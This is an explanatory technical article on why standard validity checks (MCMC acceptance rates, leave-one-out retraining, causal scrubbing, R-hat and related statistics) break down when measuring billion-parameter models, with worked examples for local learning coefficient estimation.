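# Checking measurements of large AI models when the standard validity diagnostics cannot be used

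## Three kinds of measurement, their standard checks, and how size defeats them

A validity diagnostic tests whether a measurement procedure worked, and is separate from the procedure's result. When a pharmacist checks that an empty balance reads zero before weighing a powder, the zero reading is the diagnostic and the powder's weight is the result. Most diagnostics for measuring the insides of neural networks come from classical statistics or from work on small networks. Many of them become unusable on models with millions or billions of parameters, so researchers need a substitute check. Whether the substitute is good enough is an awkward question, because a researcher might also write "the standard test doesn't work at this scale" after the standard test came out badly.

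The problem comes up in at least three lines of work: sampling parameter settings near the ones that training produced, estimating which training examples shaped an output, and testing explanations of a network's internal mechanisms.

All three kinds of measurement rely on the same few concepts. A neural network turns an input into an output using a great many adjustable numbers called parameters. The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. A language model predicts the next word of a text, so its loss is high wherever it gave the actual next word a low probability. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter changed slightly. Training adjusts the parameters in a very large number of small steps, in the direction that lowers the loss. When further steps hardly change the loss, the model has reached what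 Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls convergence. Training of large models often ends before this point.

### Sampling the settings around a trained model

The loss is like the height of the ground on a map where each place is one setting of the model's parameters. Training ends low in a valley. In some directions the ground rises at once, because the data constrain those parameters. In others it stays flat, because parameters can change together without changing any prediction. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the local learning coefficient (LLC) as a measure of a network's complexity. The LLC is roughly a count of the directions that the data constrain. It equals half the number of parameters if the data constrain every direction, and each free direction lowers it.

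Researchers cannot directly survey a valley with a billion dimensions, so they draw settings at random and measure the loss at each one. They draw from a posterior distribution, which gives each setting a probability based on how well it fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand. For the LLC, "plausible beforehand" means close to the trained setting. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) compares this to dropping marbles near the bottom of a valley and recording how high each one comes to rest. The aim is to learn roughly how many of the model's parameters could change slightly before the loss rose noticeably.

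Researchers usually draw the samples with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk designed to visit regions in proportion to their probability under the target distribution. The standard check on a classic MCMC sampler is its acceptance rate, the share of proposed moves it keeps after testing them against that distribution.

### Estimating the influence of training examples

Suppose a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose of a painkiller, and its developer wants to know which of the millions of training documents led to that answer. A document's influence on the answer is how much the answer would have changed if the model had been trained without that document.

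An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's answer would differ if a document were removed from its training data. It uses gradients to approximate how the trained parameters would shift if the document had counted for slightly less, and then how that shift would change the answer. The obvious check is leave-one-out retraining, in which researchers train the model again without the document and compare the actual change in the answer with the estimate. A less demanding check tests only the accuracy of the calculation. Influence functions need the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that records how the gradient changes as each parameter moves, and in practice researchers use a rough approximation to it. Where they can compute the exact Hessian, they can measure how much error the approximation introduces. That comparison doesn't show whether the exact formula would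 have predicted the retrained model's answer.

### Testing a circuit explanation

Language models trained on a lot of source code learn to close brackets correctly at least some of the time. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket has to be square. A researcher might propose that a few components of the network find the innermost open bracket and a few others use this information to pick the closing one. A circuit is such a subset of components and connections, together with the claim that it carries out the behaviour. Ji and colleagues worked out a bracket circuit in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, which they divide into 144 components.

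Researchers test a circuit by overwriting a component's output as the network runs, using zero, an average, or the component's value on another input, and checking how this affects the prediction. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, turned this into a systematic check. Causal scrubbing replaces activations (the network's intermediate numbers) wherever a proposed explanation of the circuit implies that the replacement should not matter, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. A complete scrubbing does this for every part of the network. The paper demonstrates the method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance and on a two-layer language model.

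### What the measurements are for

The LLC interests people in AI safety mainly as a way to watch capabilities form. *Announcing Timaeus*, the founding statement of a research group that works on its theory, describes learning as proceeding through abrupt transitions and expresses the hope that researchers who can detect and understand them could build evaluation tools that keep dangerous capabilities from developing. Ji and colleagues have a similar use in mind. Researchers assemble circuit explanations by hand, one task at a time, whereas a computer can repeat a geometric measurement over every component and every saved stage of training. If the two kinds of evidence agree, the automated measurement could be used to detect when and where a mechanism appears.

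A more immediate use of influence estimates is finding the data behind unwanted behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) lists diagnosing failures and pruning contaminated data among the aims. In *Probe based data attribution*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes a harmful behaviour that no one had planted. It arose in the OLMo 2 family of open language models during preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Goodfire ranked the preference data by estimated responsibility for the behaviour, removed the top 30,000 items or swapped their labels, and repeated that stage of training. Ai2 (2026), the institute that built OLMo, presents the work as an example of what open training data make possible, since training that improves a model overall can weaken a safeguard that no one thought to test.

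Errors in these measurements would have practical consequences. A developer who trusts a bad ranking of documents deletes harmless ones and leaves the cause in place. A monitoring team with a faulty sampler may see a transition that never happened or miss a real one.

### The result, the diagnostic and the claim

Suppose the LLC of a model rises sharply between two saved stages of training, and a team announces that the model acquired a new skill in between. The rise is the result. The diagnostic checks whether the sampler drew from the intended distribution. The team's claim needs the result, a sound procedure and some reason to think that rises of this sort accompany new skills. On the last point, Ji and colleagues explicitly say that a change in the geometry cannot by itself show which computation changed. The team could therefore make a bad claim even with a perfectly good sampler. It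 could also get the right LLC by luck from a broken one.

It also helps to specify the target quantity, which is the single number or ranking that the study will report and the check has to protect. When Lau and colleagues measured the LLC of ResNet18, an image classifier, they couldn't check their estimates against the true value, because nobody knows it for a network of that kind. Instead, they compared models that differed in one training setting, such as the batch size. If every estimate were ten per cent too high, the order of the models would stay the same and the conclusion would stand. The same error would invalidate the result of a study whose target was the LLC itself.

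With circuits, the three things tend to be hard to separate, because a circuit's score in an intervention test often has to serve as both result and diagnostic, and sometimes as the whole argument for the claim. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability research, objects to this under the heading "Validation is not identification". It criticizes researchers for supporting a causal claim with a good score on some validation metric without stating the assumptions under which the score would bear on the claim. Chan and colleagues concede a similar point about their own method, causal scrubbing, saying they cannot guarantee that an explanation that passes it is a desirable one. There is also no agreed standard. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), different interpretability methods use incompatible metrics, and evaluations may leave out negative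 results and failure cases.

### How a check becomes unusable

The most obvious problem is that some standard checks are *unaffordable*, meaning that they would still be informative if someone could pay for them. Leave-one-out retraining takes one full training run per document, so a corpus of ten million documents would need ten million runs, and a single run of a large model is already a major expense. The exact Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes a billion billion entries for a billion parameters, and it has to be inverted for the influence calculation. Classic MCMC samplers need a gradient over the entire training set at every step, as Lau and colleagues note. Complete causal scrubbing would test an explanation on every route from input to output. The graph that Ji and colleagues draw of Pythia-1B, with 16 layers of nine components each, has ten million billion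 such routes, so researchers have to group most of them together.

Other checks are *inapplicable*, meaning that even an unlimited budget would not make them usable, because the conditions that give them meaning do not hold. Influence functions, for example, assume that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, where the loss curves upwards in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because the loss has flat and downward-curving directions and training rarely runs to convergence. Standard repairs make the formula computable again, but it then estimates something other than the leave-one-out effect. An exact Hessian is therefore a weaker reference than it sounds, because even a perfect computation can measure something slightly different from that effect.

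Sometimes a method chosen to save computation makes a standard check inapplicable. Lau and colleagues avoid computing gradients over the whole training set by using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampler that adds noise to gradient steps on small batches of data. Each draw then takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. But standard SGLD keeps every move without an accept-or-reject test, so it has no acceptance rate to check.

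The subtlest case is the check that runs smoothly and comes out the same way whatever the truth is. Such a check is *uninformative*. Single-document retraining can be like this even for someone who can afford it. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, and Sindlinger and colleagues cite evidence that the leave-one-out effect is highly sensitive to it. If reshuffling the data changes the painkiller answer more than removing one document does, then one retrained model will disagree with a good influence estimate about as readily as with a bad one. (Averaging over many retrained models would help, at which point the check is unaffordable again.)

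An uninformative check can also make a measurement look better than it is. Ji and colleagues report that when they hold the standard SGLD sampler close enough to the trained model to preserve its predictions, the draws reflect only the spread that the researcher set in advance. Repeated runs should then agree closely, but their agreement would carry no information about the model. For circuits, *MechRL* (2026), which uses reinforcement-learning agents to search for them, guards against this problem by swapping the proposed circuit for a random one of the same size. If the random circuit reproduced the behaviour equally well, a high score would show only that the proposed circuit was big enough.

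### When the check ran and the answer was bad

A check has *failed* if it was practical to run, its assumptions held well enough, it could have come out either way, and the result was bad. A failed check is evidence against the measurement, whereas an unusable check leaves the measurement as uncertain as it was before.

*Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes what looks like a real instance. The researchers picked behaviours in which a fine-tuned model differed from its earlier version and ranked the training documents by their estimated responsibility for each behaviour. They then removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. Whichever ranking method they used, this was generally no more effective than removing documents at random. They also ran a positive control, a case in which they already knew which data had caused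 the bad behaviour, and filtering seemed to work there. Without that control, one could suspect that filtering and retraining never shows an effect, which would make the other results uninformative.

The failed filtering test counts most directly against the practical claim that deleting the highest-ranked documents would remove the behaviour. It counts less directly against the ranking, which might still be accurate about each document's small contribution. The same researchers found that many of the behaviours came back even when they trained on narrow slices of the data. If thousands of documents can each teach a behaviour, removing the highest-ranked ones will change little, even if the ranking is correct. A developer who wanted to defend the ranking would need a check of those individual contributions, and would still have to report that the filtering test failed.

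## What the acceptance rate tests and why it fails in large models

An LLC estimate is an average over sampled settings of a model's parameters, so a sampler that draws the wrong settings gives a wrong estimate, often with no outward sign. The acceptance rate is a good warning of this on small problems, but it is less reliable on large ones because of what it tests.

### The LLC as an average

The LLC is an exponent, λ, that describes how fast a volume shrinks. Let w₀ be a trained setting at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w₀. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. Lau and colleagues give two examples with two parameters each. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the data constrain both directions and λ is 1, half the number of parameters. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴,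 the valley is much flatter and λ is 1/4. Halving ε removes half of the volume in the first case and 16% in the second.

To avoid measuring volumes, Lau and colleagues estimate λ from an average loss:

λ̂ = nβ × [average of L(w) over the posterior − L(w₀)], with β = 1/log n

Here n is the number of training examples and L is the average loss on them. The posterior gives each setting w a density proportional to

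exp(−nβ L(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w₀‖²)

The researcher chooses γ, which sets how strongly the second term holds w near w₀. In a valley that curves upwards in every direction, each direction adds one half to the estimate if γ is small, so the estimate for a model with d parameters is the correct value, d/2.

### The accept-or-reject rule

Suppose a random walk stands at x and considers moving to y. Write π for the target density and q(y | x) for the density with which the walk proposes y when it is at x. The walk preserves the target if, for every pair of points, as much probability flows from x to y as flows back. With a(x, y) for the chance of accepting the move, the condition is

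π(x) q(y | x) a(x, y) = π(y) q(x | y) a(y, x)

Many acceptance rules satisfy this equation. The Metropolis rule (strictly, Metropolis–Hastings) makes both acceptance chances as large as possible, by setting one of them to 1 and solving for the other:

a(x, y) = min(1, R), where R = π(y) q(x | y) / [π(x) q(y | x)]

If the sampler rejects the move, it stays at x and counts x again. When y is half as probable as x, and the walk is equally likely to propose the move in either direction, the sampler accepts the move from x to y half the time. The rule depends only on the ratio of the two densities, so it works even though nobody can compute the constant that would turn the posterior formula above into probabilities.

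The proposals could be blind jumps, but a sampler does better if it uses the gradient. A Langevin proposal is

y = x + (h/2) ∇log π(x) + √h z

where z is a fresh standard normal number for each parameter and h is the step size. The gradient term pulls the walk towards probable settings, and the noise keeps it from settling at the most probable one. With infinitely small steps the two balance exactly and the walk samples π. Any real step upsets the balance, as Lam, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models*, explain for the uncorrected version of the algorithm. The size of the error is easy to work out for a single parameter whose target is a standard bell curve. The uncorrected walk settles into a bell curve with variance 1/(1 − h/4) instead of 1. At h = 0.4 that is 11% too wide, and from h = 4 upwards the walk never settles at all.

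The Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA) removes this error by putting each Langevin proposal through the Metropolis test. Its R must include the two q terms because the gradients at x and y differ, so a proposal from y back to x is not as likely as one from x to y.

### What a high or low rate reveals

A low acceptance rate in MALA means that the steps are too long for the local shape of the target. Rejecting bad moves keeps the samples valid in the long run, but the chain stays in place at most steps and may never run long enough for the samples to represent the target.

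A high acceptance rate means that each step introduces little numerical error, but the walk may still have barely moved. As h approaches zero, y hardly differs from x, R approaches 1, and the sampler accepts nearly every proposal while staying almost in place. *Optimal Scaling for the Proximal Langevin Algorithm in High Dimensions* (2022) describes this as the well-known trade-off in choosing a step size. When estimating the LLC, this failure is easily mistaken for a real result, because a walk stuck at w₀ records no excess loss and gives an estimate near zero, as a very simple model would. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) warns of this effect. In one of its experiments, repeated LLC estimates for the same trained model varied by orders of magnitude when only the sampler's settings changed.

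Even a moderate acceptance rate reflects only the places the chain has visited. Alswaidan and Varner (2026), in *Stochastic Attention via Langevin Dynamics on the Modern Hopfield Energy*, sampled from a landscape with a separate valley for each stored pattern. They used the MALA acceptance rate to confirm that the error from finite steps was negligible. But at their lower temperature, a single chain never crossed between valleys, and they covered the valleys only by starting chains in different ones. This would be harmless when estimating an LLC, because the chain is meant to stay in one valley. However, a chain that missed a long, flat arm of its own valley would have just as good an acceptance rate, and that omission would matter.

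### Why the step must shrink as the model grows

*Optimal scaling of discrete approximations to Langevin diffusions* (Roberts and Rosenthal, 1995) gives the classical theory of how acceptance depends on dimension. For example, if the target is made of d independent standard bell curves, the logarithm of R is a sum of d small contributions, one per parameter. To leading order, each has an average of −h³/32 and a variance of h³/16. Acceptance therefore depends on the product d × h³, so h has to shrink in proportion to d^(−1/3) to hold acceptance steady as d grows.

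Roberts and Rosenthal prove the same scaling for a broader class of targets. If h = ℓ²d^(−1/3), the acceptance rate in high dimensions approaches

2Φ(−Kℓ³/2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below x, and K depends on the target's shape (it is 1/4 for the bell curve). A larger ℓ means longer moves and fewer acceptances. The speed at which the walk explores is proportional to ℓ² times the acceptance rate, and it peaks where the rate is 0.574, whatever K is. Nothing dramatic happens slightly off the peak: Roberts and Rosenthal find that the sampler remains fairly efficient at rates between about 0.4 and 0.8. Blind proposals fare much worse, since their step size has to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

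If a team tunes MALA to an acceptance rate of 0.574 on a model with a million parameters and then runs it with the same h on a model with a billion, the acceptance rate falls to about 1 in 10⁷⁰, and in practice the chain never moves. This happens because, with h fixed, the number inside Φ grows with the square root of d. A thousandfold increase in parameters multiplies it by about 31.6, from −0.562 to −17.8. To get back to 0.574, the team has to cut h tenfold, and then needs about ten times as many steps to explore equally well.

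It would be a mistake to conclude that the original step size was useless for every purpose. In the bell-curve case, h at a million parameters is about 0.027. An uncorrected Langevin walk with that step has a variance about 0.7% too large in each direction, and this is as true with a billion directions as with a million. The average excess loss, from which the LLC estimate comes, would also be about 0.7% too high. The Metropolis test compares whole settings, so a billion minor discrepancies add up to an overwhelming reason to reject. For anyone who wants a single average, a near-zero acceptance rate in a very large model is thus weak evidence of a large error. (It is also no evidence of a small one.)

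These results assume an idealized target with independent parameters that share one smooth distribution, and a chain that has already reached equilibrium. *Optimal scaling and diffusion limits for the Langevin algorithm in high dimensions* (2011) derives the same exponent and the same 0.574 for a class of targets whose parameters are not independent. Unequal widths matter more. *Optimal scaling of MCMC algorithms* (2026) covers targets in which the width of the i-th component falls as 1/i^κ, for which h must shrink as d^(−2κ−1/3). With κ = 1/2, going from a million parameters to a billion would require cutting the step size by a factor of ten thousand. Real networks have some very steep directions and many flat ones, so the tenfold figure shouldn't be read as a forecast for any of them.

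The assumption about equilibrium fails at the start of every LLC run, because the chain begins at the trained setting, close to the peak of the posterior. *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning* (2024) reports that MALA with the usual scaling gets stuck there in high dimensions, and that h must shrink as d^(−1/2) instead. This happens because nearly all of a high-dimensional bell curve's probability lies some way out from its peak. A walk that starts at the peak has to move outwards to settings that are individually less probable, and the Metropolis test is more likely to reject such moves. In the million-parameter example, the chance of accepting the first step from the exact peak would be about 1 in 10⁴⁰, even though the same step size gives an acceptance rate of 0.574 later on.

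### Why SGLD drops the test

For the LLC posterior, the logarithm of R contains the term nβ[L(x) − L(y)], where L is an average over all n training examples. The return-trip term also requires the full gradient at y. Each proposal therefore requires a pass through the whole training set. Lau and colleagues' largest experiments used deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices and whose true LLC is known from theory. These experiments used a million training examples and chains of 50,000 steps. MALA would have required 50 billion single-example gradients per chain, compared with 25 million for SGLD with batches of 500.

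The SGLD update is the Langevin proposal with the full loss replaced by the loss L_B on a small batch:

w_new = w − (ε/2) [nβ ∇L_B(w) + γ(w − w₀)] + √ε z

The step size ε plays the part of h.

Running the test on a batch can give the wrong acceptance probability even when the estimate of log R is right on average, because exponentiating the estimate turns symmetric errors into asymmetric ones. Lam and colleagues work around the same problem in image generators, where the density ratio is unavailable for a different reason. Lau and colleagues consider acceptance checks possible for SGLD-type samplers, but typically either ineffective or inefficient.

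Without the test, the samples keep one error from finite steps and another from batch noise, which adds to the deliberate noise z. Wang, Ding and Huggins (2026), in *Accurate Large-sample Uncertainty Quantification using Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, note that both errors would vanish in the limit if the step size shrank towards zero during the run. But sampling usually converges much faster with a fixed step size, which is what Lau and colleagues use.

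### The acceptance rate SGLD would have had

SGLD never rejects a move, but code published by Timaeus calculates how likely MALA would have been to accept it. The code stores the parameters, gradient and loss from one step. After the next step, it calculates how likely a Langevin proposal was to make that move and how likely one would be to make the reverse move. It combines these with the change in the loss (scaled by nβ, plus the penalty for moving away from w₀), exponentiates the result and caps it at 1. It records this number, which does not affect the sampling.

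Lau and colleagues recommend choosing a step size that brings the average of these numbers to between 0.9 and 0.95. This is well above the classical optimum of 0.574, which suits a sampler that rejects bad moves. SGLD keeps them, so a higher target makes sense. (Their printed instructions say to increase the step size if the average falls below the range. This must be a slip, since they attribute low acceptance to numerical error, which longer steps make worse.) In their experience, steps that are too long inflate the LLC estimate or make the chain diverge, while steps that are too short leave the estimate too low because the chain hasn't had time to spread out. The recommended range guards mainly against steps that are too long. To detect steps that are too short, they check whether the loss along the chain has stopped rising.

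Batch noise can also corrupt the calculated rate. SGLD normally draws a new batch at each step, so the two losses in the calculation come from different examples. With a million training examples, nβ is about 72,000. If one batch is harder than the other by 0.001 in average loss, the logarithm of R shifts by 72, which is enough to make a good move certain to be rejected or a bad one certain to be accepted. Averaging over many steps doesn't fix this, because each step's acceptance probability is capped at 1, so errors that raise R can't cancel errors that lower it. Evaluating both points on the same examples would remove most of the noise but would require extra computation.

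Deep linear networks are a favourable case because Lau and colleagues generated the training data from the network itself, with almost no noise. Every batch therefore has a loss of practically zero at the true setting, and batches differ little near it. A language model's loss, by contrast, varies from text to text even after perfect training.

Even in this favourable setting, the calculated rates were uneven. The networks ranged from about a thousand to a hundred million parameters, in six size classes, and Lau and colleagues tuned the step size once per class. It fell from 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the smallest networks to 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the largest, a factor of 25. The d^(−1/3) rule would give a factor of about 46, but the amount of training data also changed between classes, so this comparison doesn't test the rule. They then plotted the average acceptance probability for each run. The values were spread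 out, with a tail of low ones that they take as a hint of unstable chains. They explain that the right step size depends on the shape of the loss as well as the size of the model. That shape differs between models and between neighbourhoods within a model, so a step that suits one network can be too long for another with the same number of parameters. They add that the runs with low acceptance may have produced poor LLC estimates.

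This creates a dilemma for studies that follow one model through training. Lau and colleagues used the same sampler settings at every checkpoint of their ResNet18 runs to keep the estimates comparable. But if the valley changes shape during training, settings that were right at the calibration checkpoint may be wrong at a later one. Lau and colleagues removed by hand the sampling runs that diverged or gave negative values, and say that these were too rare to change the curves.

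### Why convergence theorems do not fill the gap

When nobody can test each move, a proof might still guarantee that the chain converges to the right distribution. Many such proofs exist for SGLD and its relatives, but *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) concludes that their assumptions probably don't hold for neural networks.

One family of theorems requires a constant that limits how quickly the gradient can change between any two points, and another requires an auxiliary function that limits the gradient's growth in a similar way. Under either assumption, the gradient can grow at most in proportion to the distance from the centre. A loss shaped like a simple bowl meets this limit, but the loss of a network with several layers generally doesn't, because the network multiplies the weights of one layer by those of the next.

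The smallest example is a network with two weights that turns an input x into w₂w₁x. All pairs of weights with the right product are equally good, so the loss is flat along a curve of minima. The multiplication that creates this curve also makes the loss a fourth-degree polynomial, whose gradient grows with the cube of the distance from the origin. Hitchcock and Hoogland prove a general lemma that the loss of a deep linear network with N layers is, with probability one, a polynomial of degree 2N. The usual assumptions can therefore hold only when N is 1, which is also the only case without degenerate minima.

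A gradient that grows this fast can send an uncorrected sampler out of the valley. For example, suppose a Langevin walk with h = 0.01 samples a single parameter w with target density proportional to exp(−w⁴/4). If the walk reaches w = 21, the gradient step alone takes it to about −25, then to 56, then to −808, and the overshoots keep growing. Hitchcock and Hoogland cite earlier proofs that the uncorrected algorithm, even with exact gradients, diverges whenever the gradient grows faster than linearly. The term that ties w to w₀ doesn't prevent this, because its gradient grows only linearly.

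SGLD may still give good LLC estimates. The divergence results concern a chain that runs forever, and in the example above, a walk that starts near zero would take an extremely long time to get as far as 21. An LLC chain starts at the bottom of its valley and runs for perhaps a few thousand steps, so the theorems are not evidence for or against a particular LLC estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland report that samplers of this kind recover useful local information in networks with up to about 100 million parameters, and they describe the lack of an explanation as an open theoretical problem.

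### What newer tuning methods can certify

Without an acceptance rate or a theorem to guide them, researchers mostly tune by trial and error. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses a similar sampler for a related measurement, reports trying a range of values for the step size, nβ and γ at several stages of training, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. Because these settings can change an LLC so much, someone who stops adjusting them when the curve looks reasonable has partly chosen the result.

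Tan and Jiao (2026), in *HyperMC*, offer a more principled way to choose settings. Their method runs many candidates briefly, keeps the best third, gives those more time, and repeats. It scores each candidate by the kernel Stein discrepancy, which uses the gradient of the log target at the sampled points to measure how far the samples are from the target distribution. This requires neither an acceptance rate nor a set of correct samples. Under certain conditions on the accuracy of the score, Tan and Jiao prove that the selection step finds, with high probability, a nearly optimal setting among the candidates it tried, though that setting may still be bad if all the candidates are. Their experiments include Bayesian neural networks, but computing the score exactly takes a full-data gradient at every sampled point, which is one of the computations SGLD was meant to avoid.

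Wang and colleagues predict the spread of the samples from the step size, then solve for the step size that gives the spread they want. They also prove bounds on the prediction's error, which come closer to certifying accuracy than a ranking of candidates does. But the bounds require a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, and a loss with flat valleys does not meet that condition. The method also needs memory proportional to the square of the number of parameters and time proportional to the cube. Their tests used simulated regressions with 50 parameters and one neural network with two hidden layers, of two and three units. The predictions held up well on that network, even though the bounds do not apply to it.

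The closest substitute for the Metropolis test at scale comes from a different sampler. In *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026) use dynamics that would conserve energy exactly with infinitely small steps, so any change in energy indicates numerical error. Their program keeps a running estimate of the typical error, shortens the steps when errors are unusually large, and undoes any step whose error is beyond the 98th percentile. They tested the method on models with up to 22 million parameters and found that sampling failed catastrophically without this safeguard.

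The guardrail looks convincing as protection against blow-ups, but it is limited as a diagnostic because it compares each error with the chain's own recent errors. A chain whose steps were all equally bad would have few outliers and would trip the guardrail no more often than a good one. Undoing the worst steps also does not restore the target distribution, whereas the Metropolis rule would. Sommer and colleagues acknowledge that some bias remains and regard this as common to all samplers that use batch gradients.

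The remaining option is to examine the chains' output, for instance with R-hat, which compares variation between chains with variation within them. Brown (2026), in *Convergence of Independence Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms in High Dimensions*, proves that a simulation can pass such checks and still be badly wrong. The proof uses two targets that are identical up to scale except in one region, which the proposals almost never reach. Chains aimed at either target then produce the same output with high probability, so any check computed from that output gives the same result for both. If one target has little probability in that region and its chains have converged, the check passes. It then also passes for the other target, even if most of that target's probability is in the region and the chains' average is far off.

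The observed acceptance rate is computed from the output, so the same argument applies to it. Brown's theorems cover only samplers that draw proposals from one fixed distribution, regardless of the chain's current position. SGLD takes small steps along the gradient, and nobody has shown that it misses important regions in the same way. The theorems still give a reason to doubt that agreement between LLC chains is enough, especially when all the chains start from the same trained setting.

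## Checking only the number that will be reported

An LLC study reports the mean loss over the sampled weights, not the weights themselves. A scalar-specific check tests only whether that mean is stable and accurate. This is a much easier requirement than convergence of the whole distribution, and it may be the only one a sampler can meet for a large model.

Checking only the reported number saves storage, but a better reason to do it is that weights can fail to converge for reasons that have no effect on that number. Storing 1,000 draws of a billion weights at four bytes each takes 4 terabytes per chain, while the 1,000 losses take 4 kilobytes. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) applies SGLD to a model with nine billion parameters, where storing 1,000 draws would take 36 terabytes per chain. However, some checks on weights need only a running mean and variance for each weight, which take about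 8 gigabytes per chain for a billion weights.

### Why weights can disagree when losses agree

Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change the function. Doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones doesn't change it either if the network uses ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks* (2026) calls such a change a parameter-space symmetry, and argues that any quantity it alters describes the particular weights and not the learned function. Two chains could settle in different copies of one solution and differ in almost every weight while making identical predictions.

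LLC chains all start at the trained setting w₀ and stay fairly close to it, so they rarely reach the swapped copies, and the flat directions of the valley matter more. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) used chains of 4,000 steps with a step size ε of 0.00005 and a localization strength γ of 0.01. In an exactly flat direction, only the γ term limits the walk, so the target distribution has a standard deviation of 1/√γ = 10. A random walk with these settings typically gets about √(4,000 × 0.00005) ≈ 0.45 from its start. The weights would be far from converged in that direction, but the average loss would still be right because the loss does not change along it.

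But the chain's average would be right only if the direction stayed flat. If the loss began to climb at a distance of 2, the intended average would include the climb and the chain's average would not. No one could detect this from the recorded losses. A stable average is therefore evidence only about the region the chains reached, which may be much smaller than the region the posterior formula describes.

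### The standard statistics on a ten-step trace

This example uses two invented chains with ten draws each. To keep the numbers readable, nβ is 1,000 and each draw is recorded as nβ times its excess loss, so the average of a chain is its LLC estimate.

Chain 1: 51, 52, 51, 49, 48, 49, 50, 51, 50, 49 (average 50)

Chain 2: 51, 52, 53, 52, 51, 50, 51, 53, 54, 53 (average 52)

R-hat compares the variation between chains with the variation within them:

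R-hat = √{[(N − 1)/N × W + V] / W}

N is the number of draws per chain, W is the average variance within a chain, and V is the variance of the chain averages. Here N is 10, W is 1.56 and V is 2, so R-hat is 1.48, which means the chains clearly disagree. The current version first splits each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, so that drift within a chain also raises R-hat. It gives 1.27 for these chains. For a weight in the flat direction described above, the version without splitting would give about 3.6 with Carroll and colleagues' settings.

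Neighbouring draws resemble each other, so ten draws contain less information than ten independent ones. The effective sample size (ESS) corrects for this:

ESS = N / [1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)]

where ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart. In both chains ρ₁ is 0.5 and ρ₂ is negative. A simple rule is to stop adding at the first negative value, which gives an ESS of 10/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 5 per chain.

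The Monte Carlo standard error is the uncertainty in an average that comes from drawing a limited number of samples:

Monte Carlo standard error = s / √ESS

where s is the standard deviation of the draws. Each chain has a standard error of 1.25/√5 = 0.56. Pooling the chains as if they agreed would give an LLC of 51.0 with a standard error of 0.4, which looks precise but hides the gap between 50 and 52.

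The Geweke statistic needs only one chain. It compares the average A of the first 10% of draws with the average B of the last 50%:

Z = (A − B) / √(S/n_A + S/n_B)

Each n is the number of draws in its segment, and S is the variance of the draws multiplied by the same bracket as in the ESS formula. For chain 1, A is 51, B is 49.8 and S is 3.1, so Z is 0.62. Values between −2 and 2 normally count as a pass. A value outside this range often means only that the chain needs a longer burn-in, the initial draws that researchers discard. In a worked example in *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), removing the first 500 draws from a slow chain changed Z from −3.4 to −1.8.

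Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019), in *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, recommend running at least four chains from diverse starting points and requiring an R-hat below 1.01 and an ESS above 400. The older R-hat limit was 1.1, but they found that the statistic can fall below this well before the chains converge. The traditional R-hat can also miss a chain with the right average but the wrong spread, as it did in their simulations when one chain in four had only a third of the others' variance. Their version replaces each draw with its rank, which reduces the influence of extreme values, and repeats the calculation on distances from the median, which detects unequal spreads. Moins, Arbel and colleagues (2022), in *On the use of a local R̂ to improve MCMC convergence diagnostic*, compare the chains at each quantile of the distribution.

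The statistics aren't interchangeable. Roy (2019), in *Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo*, tested a badly designed sampler on a distribution whose true average is 1. After 1,000 draws its Geweke score was 0.6, which indicates no problem, yet after more than 300,000 draws its average was still only 0.78. R-hat did reveal the problem, with values above 16 for four chains started at different points. With a well-designed sampler, R-hat fell below 1.1 within 100 draws, when the estimate was 1.11 with a standard error of 0.11. Agreement between chains is therefore little evidence of precision, so the standard error has to be reported with R-hat.

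### Weights and predictions in Bayesian neural networks

The best early evidence that predictions can converge even when the weights do not comes from Bayesian neural networks, which average the predictions of many sampled weight settings. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on 512 specialized processors. HMC is a sampler that makes long gradient-guided moves and tests each one against the full training set. On the image dataset CIFAR-10, their three chains took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training.

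Izmailov and colleagues then calculated R-hat for both the weights and the predicted probabilities on test examples. About 91% of the predictions on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, a set of film reviews, had an R-hat below 1.1. Most weights also had a low R-hat, but enough had a very high one to show that the chains were sampling different distributions of weights. The researchers concluded that the chains mixed better in predictions than in weights, and that the predictions mattered most.

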